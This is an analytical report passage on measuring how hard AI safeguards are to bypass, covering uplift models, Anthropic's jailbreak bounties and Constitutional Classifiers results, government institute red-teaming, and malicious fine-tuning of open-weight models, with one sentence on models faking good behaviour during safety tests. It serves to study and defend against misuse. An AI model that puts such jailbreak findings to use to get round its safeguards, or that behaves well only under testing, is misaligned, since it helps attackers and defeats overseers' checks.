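Here r is a number of requests, Q is the number a novice would make per week, and E(r) is the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. Someone who needs 50 answers and asks for five a week needs 10 weeks with the unprotected assistant. If evasion takes another 15 weeks, they have the same chance of success after 25 weeks as they would have had after 10 without safeguards. Red-teaming supplies only E(r), so experts have to estimate everything else, partly using tests of what the model can do.

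If the safeguards added 30 weeks, the formula would give fewer completed attempts with the assistant than without it. Real attackers would probably notice that the assistant was slowing them down and stop using it, so it seems safer to count a negative result as zero.

Averages can also mislead. Suppose evasion takes no time for half of the 1,000 people and 30 weeks for the other half. The average delay is still 15 weeks. Of the 500 who face no delay, 100 would persist for the 10 weeks they need. The other 500 would finish sooner without the assistant, in 30 weeks, and 15 of them would persist that long. That makes 115 completed attempts, so the assistant adds 85 rather than 10. This is a good reason to measure a curve for every tester and to keep the differences between testers in the combined estimate, as Clymer and colleagues do.

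### When somebody shares a jailbreak

The estimate of 10 added attempts assumes that each attacker has to find their own way past the safeguards. If one person publishes a universal jailbreak, anyone who copies it no longer needs the 15 weeks, and the estimate returns to 170. Many more people can look for jailbreaks after release than before, and most of those who find and share one may have no harmful plans.

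Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing for as long as the model is in use. Its red team may spend months looking for jailbreaks, including on social media, and may buy them with as much money as a novice would have. The developer also offers a bounty for jailbreaks and buys them on black markets at prices a novice could afford. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

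Whether a month is fast enough depends on how quickly harm follows a jailbreak. The researchers simulated this with attempts that start at random times and safeguards that stop working completely at some point. After that, risk grows gradually, because people still have to do the rest of the work. With the example settings, risk took three months to pass the threshold.

In the invented example, someone who starts on the day the jailbreak appears needs 10 weeks. But someone already 20 weeks into a 25-week attempt, with the delays spread evenly, has done 8 of the 10 weeks of actual work and can finish in 2, so a one-month response comes too late. The simulation accounts for such cases but not for new attackers who might be attracted by news of a working jailbreak, which could make the three months too optimistic.

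The choice of a month is arbitrary, as the researchers say. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 with a retrained filter 19 days after the export controls, which suggests that a developer can fix a narrow bypass within a month, at least if it switches the model off in the meantime. Some harms take only a few days or a handful of requests to cause, and Clymer and colleagues leave open how a developer could justify a release in those cases.

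### How thorough the testing must be

The model requires a measured delay that real attackers are unlikely to beat, not a minimum number of test hours. If attackers needed only half as long as the testers did, the true delay in the example would be 7.5 weeks and an attempt would take 17.5 weeks. If 8% of people would persist that long, the assistant would add 50 attempts, five times the estimate.

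The testers therefore have to be at least as skilled as the attackers the developer assumes. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring contractors with a record of getting past safeguards, and adding participants from a public bounty programme for variety. Testers also need at least the same resources as the assumed attackers: internet access, other AI models, a cash budget, and any information about the safeguards that users will have. Anthropic's public competition did not meet this standard because it gave competitors no API access.

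Motivation is harder to arrange. In the example, contractors earn a flat wage plus a bonus for the risk they demonstrate, and bounty hunters earn money only for requests they get the model to answer. Contractors may not own shares in the company, since shareholders benefit when a test finds no problems. To keep everyone trying, the developer also drops contractors who do much worse than the others, but this could discourage people from spending weeks on an unusual idea that might fail.

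The safeguards in the test must be no stronger than the ones users will face. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak can get the whole set of requests answered in an afternoon, whereas a real attacker would have to do other work between questions and might lose the jailbreak to the next daily patch. The developer in the example therefore patches during the test after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. Clymer and colleagues consider this cautious because their hypothetical experts judge that a novice can't use more than three answers a day. If attackers can use ten, the test makes patching look more effective than it is.

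The model must also behave in the test as it will after release. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues argued that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. A developer would have to check this again for each new model.

A developer can deal with many of these doubts by choosing the more pessimistic figure each time. But a long series of such choices can cause alarm about a model that is safe enough, and Clymer and colleagues warn against "crying wolf". They consider it an open research problem to develop reliable tests that don't depend on such large safety margins.

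### Harmful text and what people do with it

Wang and colleagues think much published red-teaming focuses on the wrong thing. Researchers often look for a single message that makes a chatbot misbehave, while real users hold long conversations and may use tools or the chatbot's memory. Attacks that need unlimited attempts are also unrealistic when the company can ban the user or patch the model. They want researchers to test the whole system, including the monitoring that finds malicious users and the people who respond to it. They also want each safeguard tested alone, because a strong safeguard can hide the flaws of a weak one, and two safeguards that miss the same requests may be no better than one.

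The example safety case avoids much of this criticism because it counts bans and patches and specifies its attackers. But the criticism still partly applies to how it models bans. In the model, a ban only takes up the attacker's time, but the example developer also reports the worst users to the police. Some people would probably give up at that point, in which case the model would understate what the safeguards achieve.

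Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, without testing whether a person could act on it or what the same person could have done with a search engine. They propose experiments with three conditions: people working with ordinary tools, the AI system working alone, and people working with the AI system. Comparing the three shows whether the person contributes anything or only passes on the model's answer.

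This is a fair criticism of a test that only counts harmful answers. Clymer and colleagues go further by modeling how much sooner an attacker would succeed. But in their example, experts estimate this, and no one observes novices attempting the task. The experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues propose could replace part of that estimate. A developer could add a fourth group that uses the safeguarded assistant and measure the effect of the safeguards directly, although participants would need enough weeks to look for jailbreaks.

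Such experiments also have problems. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine published results on harmful tasks, four of them without a sample size. In one of these, people who drafted plans for acquiring bioweapons scored 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4. In another study, 15 teams planning attacks did slightly worse with a model than without one, though the difference was not statistically significant. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a more recent trial, from March 2026, that gave novices several frontier models at once, but still calls the field's methods immature.

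Researchers also can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless substitute tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues would accept a substitute if results on it predict results on similar tasks well enough. They suggest an R² above 0.25, meaning the substitute explains more than a quarter of the variation in those results. Their appendix instead sets the minimum at a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%, so a substitute could meet either standard and still leave most of the variation unexplained.

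Their measure of uplift is performance with AI divided by performance without it. This ratio makes different tasks easier to compare, but it doesn't show the scale of the harm. A rise from 1% to 2% has the same ratio as a rise from 30% to 60%. If nobody succeeds without the model and one person succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite. Clymer and colleagues instead use the difference between expected harm with and without the model, which seems more useful for a release decision as long as the inputs are sound.

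### Guesses about the attackers

Small errors in those inputs can greatly change the result. In the invented example, 4% of people persist for 25 weeks. If the true share is 6%, the safeguarded assistant adds 30 attempts instead of 10, and a red team can't find this error even if it measures the delay perfectly.

One trial allows a rare comparison of expert predictions with the results. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others could also use language models from mid-2025, including several without their biosecurity safeguards. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate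 predictions.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best but were the least accurate, although there were only 17 of them. The percentages mean that about five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit from the models. It is also weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

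Experts have also made the opposite mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 top forecasters. Most of them thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. So experts underestimated how quickly models would do well on a test and overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory. A developer can't correct for both errors by raising every expert estimate.

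In the same survey, the median expert put the risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% with countermeasures. These included mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers as well as protection against jailbreaks, so the figures don't show how much of the reduction the experts would credit to AI companies.

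Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, shows how uncertain a final estimate of risk can be. He models lone attackers who try to start an epidemic. If AI gave another 10% of science and engineering graduates the ability to make influenza virus, and also helped attackers plan, he would expect about 14,000 deaths a year, compared with 2,000 now. His 90% range for the higher figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000. A developer whose risk threshold fell within that range could hardly claim to have shown that the risk was below the threshold.

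In Righetti's scenario, AI also doubles the share of graduates who attempt an attack in a given year. Clymer and colleagues keep the number of attempts fixed and say that a developer can make this assumption safe by choosing its figures cautiously, but this is difficult. If the safeguarded assistant attracts another 1,000 people who are as persistent as the first 1,000, there would be 80 completed attempts, 50 more than without the assistant. A developer who foresees this and enters 2,000 people in the model gets an increase of only 20, because the model also includes the newcomers when calculating the number of completed attempts without the assistant.

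The comparison with "no assistant" becomes harder to define when there are competitors. FAR.AI warns in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that attackers stopped by one model's safeguards could look for another model that helps them. In the example, if an unprotected rival already lets people finish in 10 weeks, a second assistant adds nothing, with or without safeguards. Every developer could then excuse weak safeguards by pointing to the others. A regulator would probably do better to set one baseline for all developers.

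### From novices to skilled groups

The example safety case covers only novices, so the developer has to show separately that the assistant can't add serious risk through anyone else. To show this, the developer would rely on experts' interpretation of capability tests. Anthropic made this kind of judgement when it concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of the CB-2 level. If the experts are wrong, the safety case fails even if every measurement of the safeguards is right.

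New figures alone would not make the uplift model fit skilled groups. Such a group can hire jailbreak specialists, so contractors who outperform novices may not outperform these attackers. The group may also need only a few answers, which makes the start of the evasion curve more important than the rest. Its members can divide the work, whereas the model treats an attempt as one person's time.

The assistant may also help skilled people and novices by different amounts. Righetti assumes that about 20% of people with a doctorate in laboratory biology could make a virus today, and that 40% could in his AI scenario. For science and engineering graduates, the share rises from 1% to 11%. These are estimates, not measurements, but they show why a developer can't just scale up the effect on novices.

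For cyberattacks, researchers have begun to model more capable attackers directly. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* considers separately what moderately skilled people can do, whether they are willing to do it, and how much damage would follow. Their main obstacle is developing an "elite exploit", which spreads through widely used software without user action. If AI enabled a quarter of them to do this, the researchers think the added damage could plausibly reach billions of dollars a year. The average delay over fifty requests may matter little to a group that needs only one exploit.

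*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also covers several levels of attacker, but it assumes that they already have access to the AI capabilities they need, so its estimate is for unprotected models. To include safeguards, a developer would have to run new evasion tests for each level, with testers at least as skilled as the attackers at that level. The developer may struggle to find and hire testers as skilled as the most capable attackers.

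## Tests run by the developers

One way to find skilled attackers is to pay for successful attacks. Anthropic has done this several times for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters it places around its models. It trains them on examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filters should allow and block. One list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic has published results for successive versions since January 2025, so readers can see how a null result held up when more people tried to bypass the filters.

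### The first bounty

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a test that Anthropic ran through the bounty platform HackerOne. The company invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, experienced red-teamers and motivated newcomers. It counted 183 as active because they had sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. Participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic described the system's architecture to them and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got the model to answer. It paid out $95,000 over two months.

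A language model graded each answer against a rubric listing details that a model without safeguards usually gives for that question. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average score of the model without safeguards. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and Anthropic announced that nobody had found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours of testing. The 3,000-hour figure is the low end of an estimate from usage logs, which has a central value of 4,720 hours and a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers warn that the estimate may be too high because they calibrated it with the hours participants reported.

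The result also depends on the criterion. Nine reports passed on more than six of the ten questions, but none passed on more than five when the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave. Under that stricter criterion, no participant passed on more than six questions even with all their reports combined. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, since a method that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps.

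Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because they expect a non-expert to need help at nearly every step of making a weapon. They sketch a model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. The chance of detailed answers at ten steps in a row is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They call the model illustrative. It assumes that the steps are independent, which seems doubtful because a jailbreak that works on one question is more likely to work on the next. An attacker can also look up a missing step elsewhere. Willison's objection applies most strongly to attackers who already know much of the process and need only a few answers.

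The scores were not very reliable either. The researchers found that the most successful participants had mostly exploited the grading rather than bypassed the filters. For instance, very long answers could score points through length alone. Some passing answers would probably have helped an attacker less than their scores indicated.

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a bug that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the filter had flagged an answer. Anthropic excluded the report from the result because the filter itself had worked, although someone with harmful plans would still have got the answers. However, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) counts jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities. By that standard, the first bounty arguably did not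 end in a null result.

The filters Anthropic tested in its bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it could hardly have sold that system. It then trained cheaper filters against chemical weapons, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It tested these with automatically generated attacks instead of another bounty. Of about 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 4.4% worked, compared with 86% when the model had no filters. No single jailbreak method got the model to answer all ten of the test's questions.

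### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to bypass the chemical weapons filters on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the rules and results. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions in turn, and an automatic grader decided whether each answer was good enough. Anthropic offered no prize money until 5 February, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

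Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because its finder had to change it considerably for some questions. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

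The challenge took about 3,700 hours of work and more than 300,000 chats. Anthropic reported 339 participants, but according to its ASL-3 report, that figure includes only people who got past the first question. More people must have tried, so the 339 figure can't be compared directly with the 183 active participants in the bounty.

The challenge is consistent with the earlier null result. Under the 3/T rule, where T is the hours of testing, 4,720 hours without a find mean the rate could still be as high as one find per 1,570 hours. The challenge produced one in about 3,700 hours, which is below that limit. It was not a clean retest, however, because the filters, the questions and the feedback to participants had all changed.

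Anthropic argues that two of the conditions made the participants' work easier than a real attacker's would be. Participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unpatched all week. The feedback seems to have mattered, since participants needed at least 40 rounds of it to pass the sixth question.

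The grader also refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run. Most of the people affected tried again. Anthropic itself regraded the submissions of the two participants who had passed seven levels but not the eighth.

Anthropic estimates that each of the four winners worked for at least 33 hours, and that they averaged 50. These figures are a useful first measurement of how long it takes to bypass the safeguards, but they cover only people who succeeded within a week. The typical time is probably longer, because the figures leave out those who worked as long and failed, and those who would have succeeded in the second week. Some attackers will be faster than is typical, though, and the best jailbreakers may not have entered.

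### The evidence for ASL-3

Three months later, Anthropic used both tests in its argument for activating the ASL-3 protections. It set no numerical target for robustness because it thought nobody could yet use real-world statistics to quantify the risk of AI-assisted CBRN weapons. It aimed to put "significant obstacles" in the most likely paths to harm, and in particular to end a situation in which almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak.

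Anthropic was open about an important weakness in this evidence, which was that neither group of testers had attacked the filters it was about to deploy. The new filters were smaller and had to block fewer innocent requests, so they might be easier to get past. Its tests of the release version were mainly automatic:

| Automated test before release | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 known jailbreak variations of 25 biology questions | 99.7% |
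| Successful attacks from an earlier bounty | 98.3% |
| Requests from Anthropic's own trial of planning a biological attack | 100% |
| VCT, a public test of virology troubleshooting | 72.3% |
| WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |

Anthropic did not expect to block everything in the two public tests, because those tests leave out the most dangerous material. The older system blocked 93.1% of the bounty attacks, and the new one let through about a quarter as many as the older one did. That is encouraging, but the attackers had designed those attacks against an early version of the filters. Attackers who could study the new filters would presumably have designed different attacks.

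Testers also attacked the release version, through the bounty programme and other red-teaming. They found several methods that extracted relevant information, most of it much poorer than a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic did not state how many testers took part, how many hours they spent or how many methods they found. It wrote that it had effective fixes for all the methods, but did not describe a retest by the people who had found them.

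It did publish an experiment on how fast it can make repairs. Researchers split about 16,000 prompts from the first bounty by date, had a language model write variations on the earlier attacks, and trained a new filter on these variations. The share of later attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation one to two hours, although deploying a new filter could take days. However, the share of requests wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of harmless but difficult biology questions.

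Few outsiders could repair a safeguard that quickly, or at all. But the later attacks in this experiment came from people still working against the old filter. A better test would have had the same people attack the new filter and measured how long they took to get past it. Anthropic expected repairs of fundamental weaknesses to take weeks or months.

### What a jailbreak is worth to a novice

Anthropic also tested whether a working jailbreak would help a novice. It gave 24 people with a scientific or technical background, but no experience in biology, up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, and eight had a model without safeguards. The other eight had the model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans.

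The people with the unguarded model did significantly better than both other groups. Those with the jailbreak, despite getting an extra day because of technical problems, did only about as well as those with just the internet. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak greatly reduced the model's usefulness, but warned against assuming the same of other jailbreaks.

This experiment comes close to measuring safeguards directly, which Clymer and colleagues' uplift model does not do. Participants received a finished jailbreak, so the experiment also removes the delay and isolates the loss of quality. With eight people per group, however, it could easily have failed to detect a moderate benefit from the jailbreak.

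Other measurements suggest that the loss in answer quality varies a lot. In the public challenge, the jailbroken answers' average rubric scores on the eight questions added up to about 69% of the unguarded model's total. On the second question the jailbreaks scored higher than the unguarded model, 4.8 to 4.4, although Anthropic wrote that the unguarded model consistently scored much higher. The winners had no reason to improve an answer once it had passed. In a later test on difficult science questions, one jailbreak method reduced Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%. An attacker who can choose between methods would use the one that lowers the score less.

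Anthropic's case for ASL-3 allowed for some jailbreaks. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year. It also expected attackers to need guidance over weeks or months, so the potential harm depends on whether those days are scattered or consecutive. An attacker would struggle to get that guidance through isolated one-day gaps, but might get enough of it in a two-month gap.

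Anthropic counted on its bounty programme, which paid between $1,500 and $26,000, to learn of jailbreaks early. It calculated that a skilled person who needs 50 hours to find a high-quality universal jailbreak would earn $520 an hour, but that figure applies only to people who succeed. Participants in the public challenge found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, and at that rate the same reward comes to about $7 per hour of searching. Experts confident in their skill may still find the bounty attractive, but the average participant would earn more in most other jobs.

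### Four later versions

Anthropic continued to pay people to attack its filters and found that the older design was weaker than the first results had suggested. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions. The last-generation filters checked the model's inputs and outputs separately, and attackers learned to exploit this. The replacement, an exchange classifier, reads each answer together with the question. The two-stage version first screens traffic with a filter that needs less compute. The final "production-grade" version uses a probe for that first screening, as Fable 5's cyber filter does.

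Participants attacked each version through an API, trying to get it to answer eight CBRN questions. The maximum reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In the table, a universal jailbreak is one that did this for all eight.

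| Version | Model behind it | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Of these, universal | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

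The people who found the four universal jailbreaks on the last generation reported taking 27 hours on average. The one universal jailbreak on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The number of testers is not stated for any version, and total hours are given only for the production-grade version, at an estimated 1,736.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the production-grade system as substantially more robust, with one high-risk vulnerability found in 198,000 queries and no universal jailbreak found so far. The system probably is more robust, but these counts are weak evidence for it. If it were no better than the last generation, the expected counts would be about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities and 1.1 universal jailbreaks. Assuming each discovery is independent, there would still be a 12% chance of finding at most one high-risk vulnerability and a 32% chance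 of finding no universal jailbreak. The result is close to what chance would produce if the system were no better than the two-stage version.

For the two newer versions, Anthropic had also changed the rewards, paying more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. This was sensible, as it directed people towards the most dangerous attacks, but it gave them less reason to report an attack that answered six of eight questions, which also counts as a high-risk vulnerability. At the same time, Anthropic replaced four of the questions and gave participants sample questions with their rubrics, which should have made the work easier. It's hard to say which change had the larger effect.

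Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The zero in the table therefore applies only to the bounty's participants. The paper doesn't state whether those experts also attacked the production-grade version. If they did not, that version's clean record may partly reflect who tested it.

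The improvement in cost is much clearer. The production-grade filters need about one-fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier and add roughly 1% to the cost of running a large model. Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the first paper to 0.05%. Compared with the last-generation filters in the table, refusals fell by about a third, and the exchange and two-stage versions refused slightly fewer harmless requests than the production-grade one.

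Cheap filters matter for safety because a company can afford to run them on all its traffic, but they only work when they are switched on. Cunningham and colleagues report that infrastructure bugs created effective jailbreaks during development, as the 128-token error had in the first bounty. A much larger gap came to light in August 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the filters had been off for contractors for 11 months. Anthropic downgraded the verdict it had given in February.

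There are fewer contractors than members of the public, and more is known about them, so the danger may have been modest. Still, Anthropic had written in 2025 that if an outage of its output filters led to harmful queries being answered, it would consider that somewhat worse than a period with a universal jailbreak available, though it expected such events to be rare. A bounty could not have found this gap, because bounty participants attack a system with its filters on.

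### The newest Claude models

For its 2026 models, Anthropic has shifted much of its attention to cyberattacks and changed how it reports the results. In June, its main finding for Fable 5 was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. In the summaries of its September system cards, the company instead writes that it has found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak.

| Model | Main result for cyber safeguards | Effort given in the summary | Filter setting |
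|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | No evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak | Not stated | Wider safety margin, but fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch |
| Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | No evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak | Not stated | Temporarily wider safety margin |

A severity standard can be more informative than a universality standard, because a narrow jailbreak may unlock something very dangerous. But it requires more judgement, and readers can't compare the September results with the June result.

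The filters seem to matter more for Opus 5.5 than for earlier models, because its own refusals would give less protection if the filters failed. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent that carries out tasks with tools, without the additional safeguards used in production. Of the models compared, it refused malicious requests least often and was the most willing to help with legitimate security work.

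Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test of Claude's cyber filters at different levels of access. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten challenges that required it to plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations. For ordinary users, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. For customers with Defense Access, which covers work such as malware analysis, the filters blocked 46 attempts and the model completed the other four. For those with Red Team Access, which also covers authorised simulated attacks, the filters blocked none and the model completed 34.

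The Red Team results show that the model could do most of these operations, so the filters explain the 50 failures, rather than a lack of ability. But the report mentions no attempt to disguise the requests, so the test measures what the filters recognise, not how hard they are to bypass. The 95% upper bound on the share that would get through is about 6% if each attempt counts as one trial, but about 26% if each challenge does.

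The newest models in Anthropic's *Announcements* are Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, from 9 November 2026. According to Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*, the company says that Fable 5.2 has about 55% fewer unneeded safety blocks than its predecessor. A developer can achieve this by making the filter more accurate, which would not reduce safety, or by making it less sensitive, which might reduce safety a lot. Testers would have to attack Fable 5.2 and its predecessor with the same effort to find out which happened.

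### When users can train the safeguards away

Anthropic can add and retrain filters because it runs the models on its own or its partners' computers. OpenAI can do the same for its closed models. Cunningham and colleagues note that ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 also have two stages of filtering, although the first stage detects sensitive topics rather than jailbreaks.

None of this works for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can run such a model without filters and train it further until it stops refusing. A red team that tried to jailbreak the original version would learn little about what a determined attacker could do with it.

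Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove the safeguards and measured how much harm the models could then help them do. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they used "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

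Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability level in both fields. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public through open-weight models, but did not substantially advance them. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

This approach answers a more useful question than a jailbreak test would, and OpenAI has more expertise and computing power than most attackers. The conclusion still depends on how well the researchers trained the model. If somebody later finds a better training method, OpenAI can't patch or recall the copies that people have already downloaded. The comparison with other open models is also weak because a series of releases may add a lot to what is already available, even if each one adds only a little.

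### Who decides when a test ends

Developers have access that outsiders rarely get. Anthropic could compare jailbroken answers with those of a model without safeguards, give novices a working jailbreak, and train a new filter in under an hour. It also published findings that weakened its own claims, including the universal jailbreak in the public challenge and the experts' success against the two-stage filters.

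But the company that sells the model also chooses the questions, defines a universal jailbreak, decides which successes count and controls how long the search lasts. If Anthropic had ended the public challenge after five days, it could have reported a second null result, with more attackers than the first. The later successes are on record because Anthropic had announced a closing date in advance and kept to it. The paper does not state how Anthropic decided when to stop testing the production-grade filters, on which people spent 1,736 hours.

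## Tests run by government institutes

Government institutes, which don't sell AI models, also try to bypass AI safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested leading systems since November 2023. It and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI under voluntary agreements, both before and after release. They report weaknesses to the company so that it can fix them. The company still decides whether to give the institutes access and what to show them.

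### What the testers see and how long they have

The two companies described this access in September 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists prototypes of new filters, documents on how the safeguards work and where they are weak, and live access to the filters' scores. Anthropic also supplied versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on the unprotected version, then adapt it as they added each layer of defence.

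UK AISI had similar access at OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The institute's testers could read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off account bans for them, so they could send any number of suspicious requests, which would eventually get an ordinary user banned.

These advantages make a tester more likely to find a jailbreak if there is one, which in Kaur's terms raises q1. A failed search by these testers would therefore be better evidence that no jailbreak exists than a failed search by outsiders who had only the finished product. However, a successful search is weaker evidence about ordinary attackers, who have none of these advantages.

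Government institutes are shorter of time than of access. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute called tight deadlines before a release a key challenge, and described three tiers of testing as an ideal it was working towards. An automated test takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A standard test, which can include new attack strategies and some expert red-teaming, takes one to two weeks. The deepest assessments of safeguards take several weeks. The institute also noted that red-teamers usually test each scenario only once, so even several weeks of work may produce only one trial per scenario.

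Later safeguard testing was less tied to single releases. UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. Anthropic kept in daily contact with the government testers during critical phases, and found that the testers uncovered more complex weaknesses when they worked on a system for longer. Neither company published how many hours the institutes spent on testing.

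### Ten minutes and seven hours

UK AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, after testing more than 30 systems. The institute's red-teamers had found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of malicious requests, in every system whose safeguards they tested. Answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

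The best-known result compares how hard it was to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply an already public attack on the first system, while bypassing the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The UK government summarised this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

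That summary is more general than the evidence allows. UK AISI did not name the two systems, so readers can't tell whether one company improved its safeguards or the second system came from a company that had always invested more in them. Safeguards can differ widely between companies even at the same point in time. Xander Davies, whose team at the institute carries out these attacks, said in *State of Jailbreaks* that some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours, a tenfold difference.

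The comparison also uses only one time for each system. If jailbreaks turned up at a constant average rate, the second of two equally robust systems would still take at least 40 times as long to jailbreak as the first in about 2% of comparisons. Under the same assumption, a 95% interval for the true ratio would run from about 1 to 1,600. These figures are the writer's own calculation, and the constant-rate assumption fits badly because the first attack was already known. The second system's safeguards were very probably better, but the factor of 40 is too uncertain to measure how fast safeguards are improving.

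According to Davies, the same people took about five hours to bypass one model's safeguards for protected biological requests, but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Because both figures concern the same model, differences between companies can't explain the roughly thirtyfold gap.

He attributes the gap to the companies' decision to build dedicated defences for a small set of requests. UK AISI adds that a developer can more easily block a subject that has few harmless uses, because fewer customers will complain. Even within a protected subject, its testers found malicious requests that a model would answer without any jailbreak. A time to jailbreak therefore means little without the subject and the criterion for success.

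More capable models don't seem to become much safer on their own. UK AISI and Gray Swan compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.097), with capability accounting for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. UK AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. This fits Davies's comparison, in which the model was equally capable in both cases.

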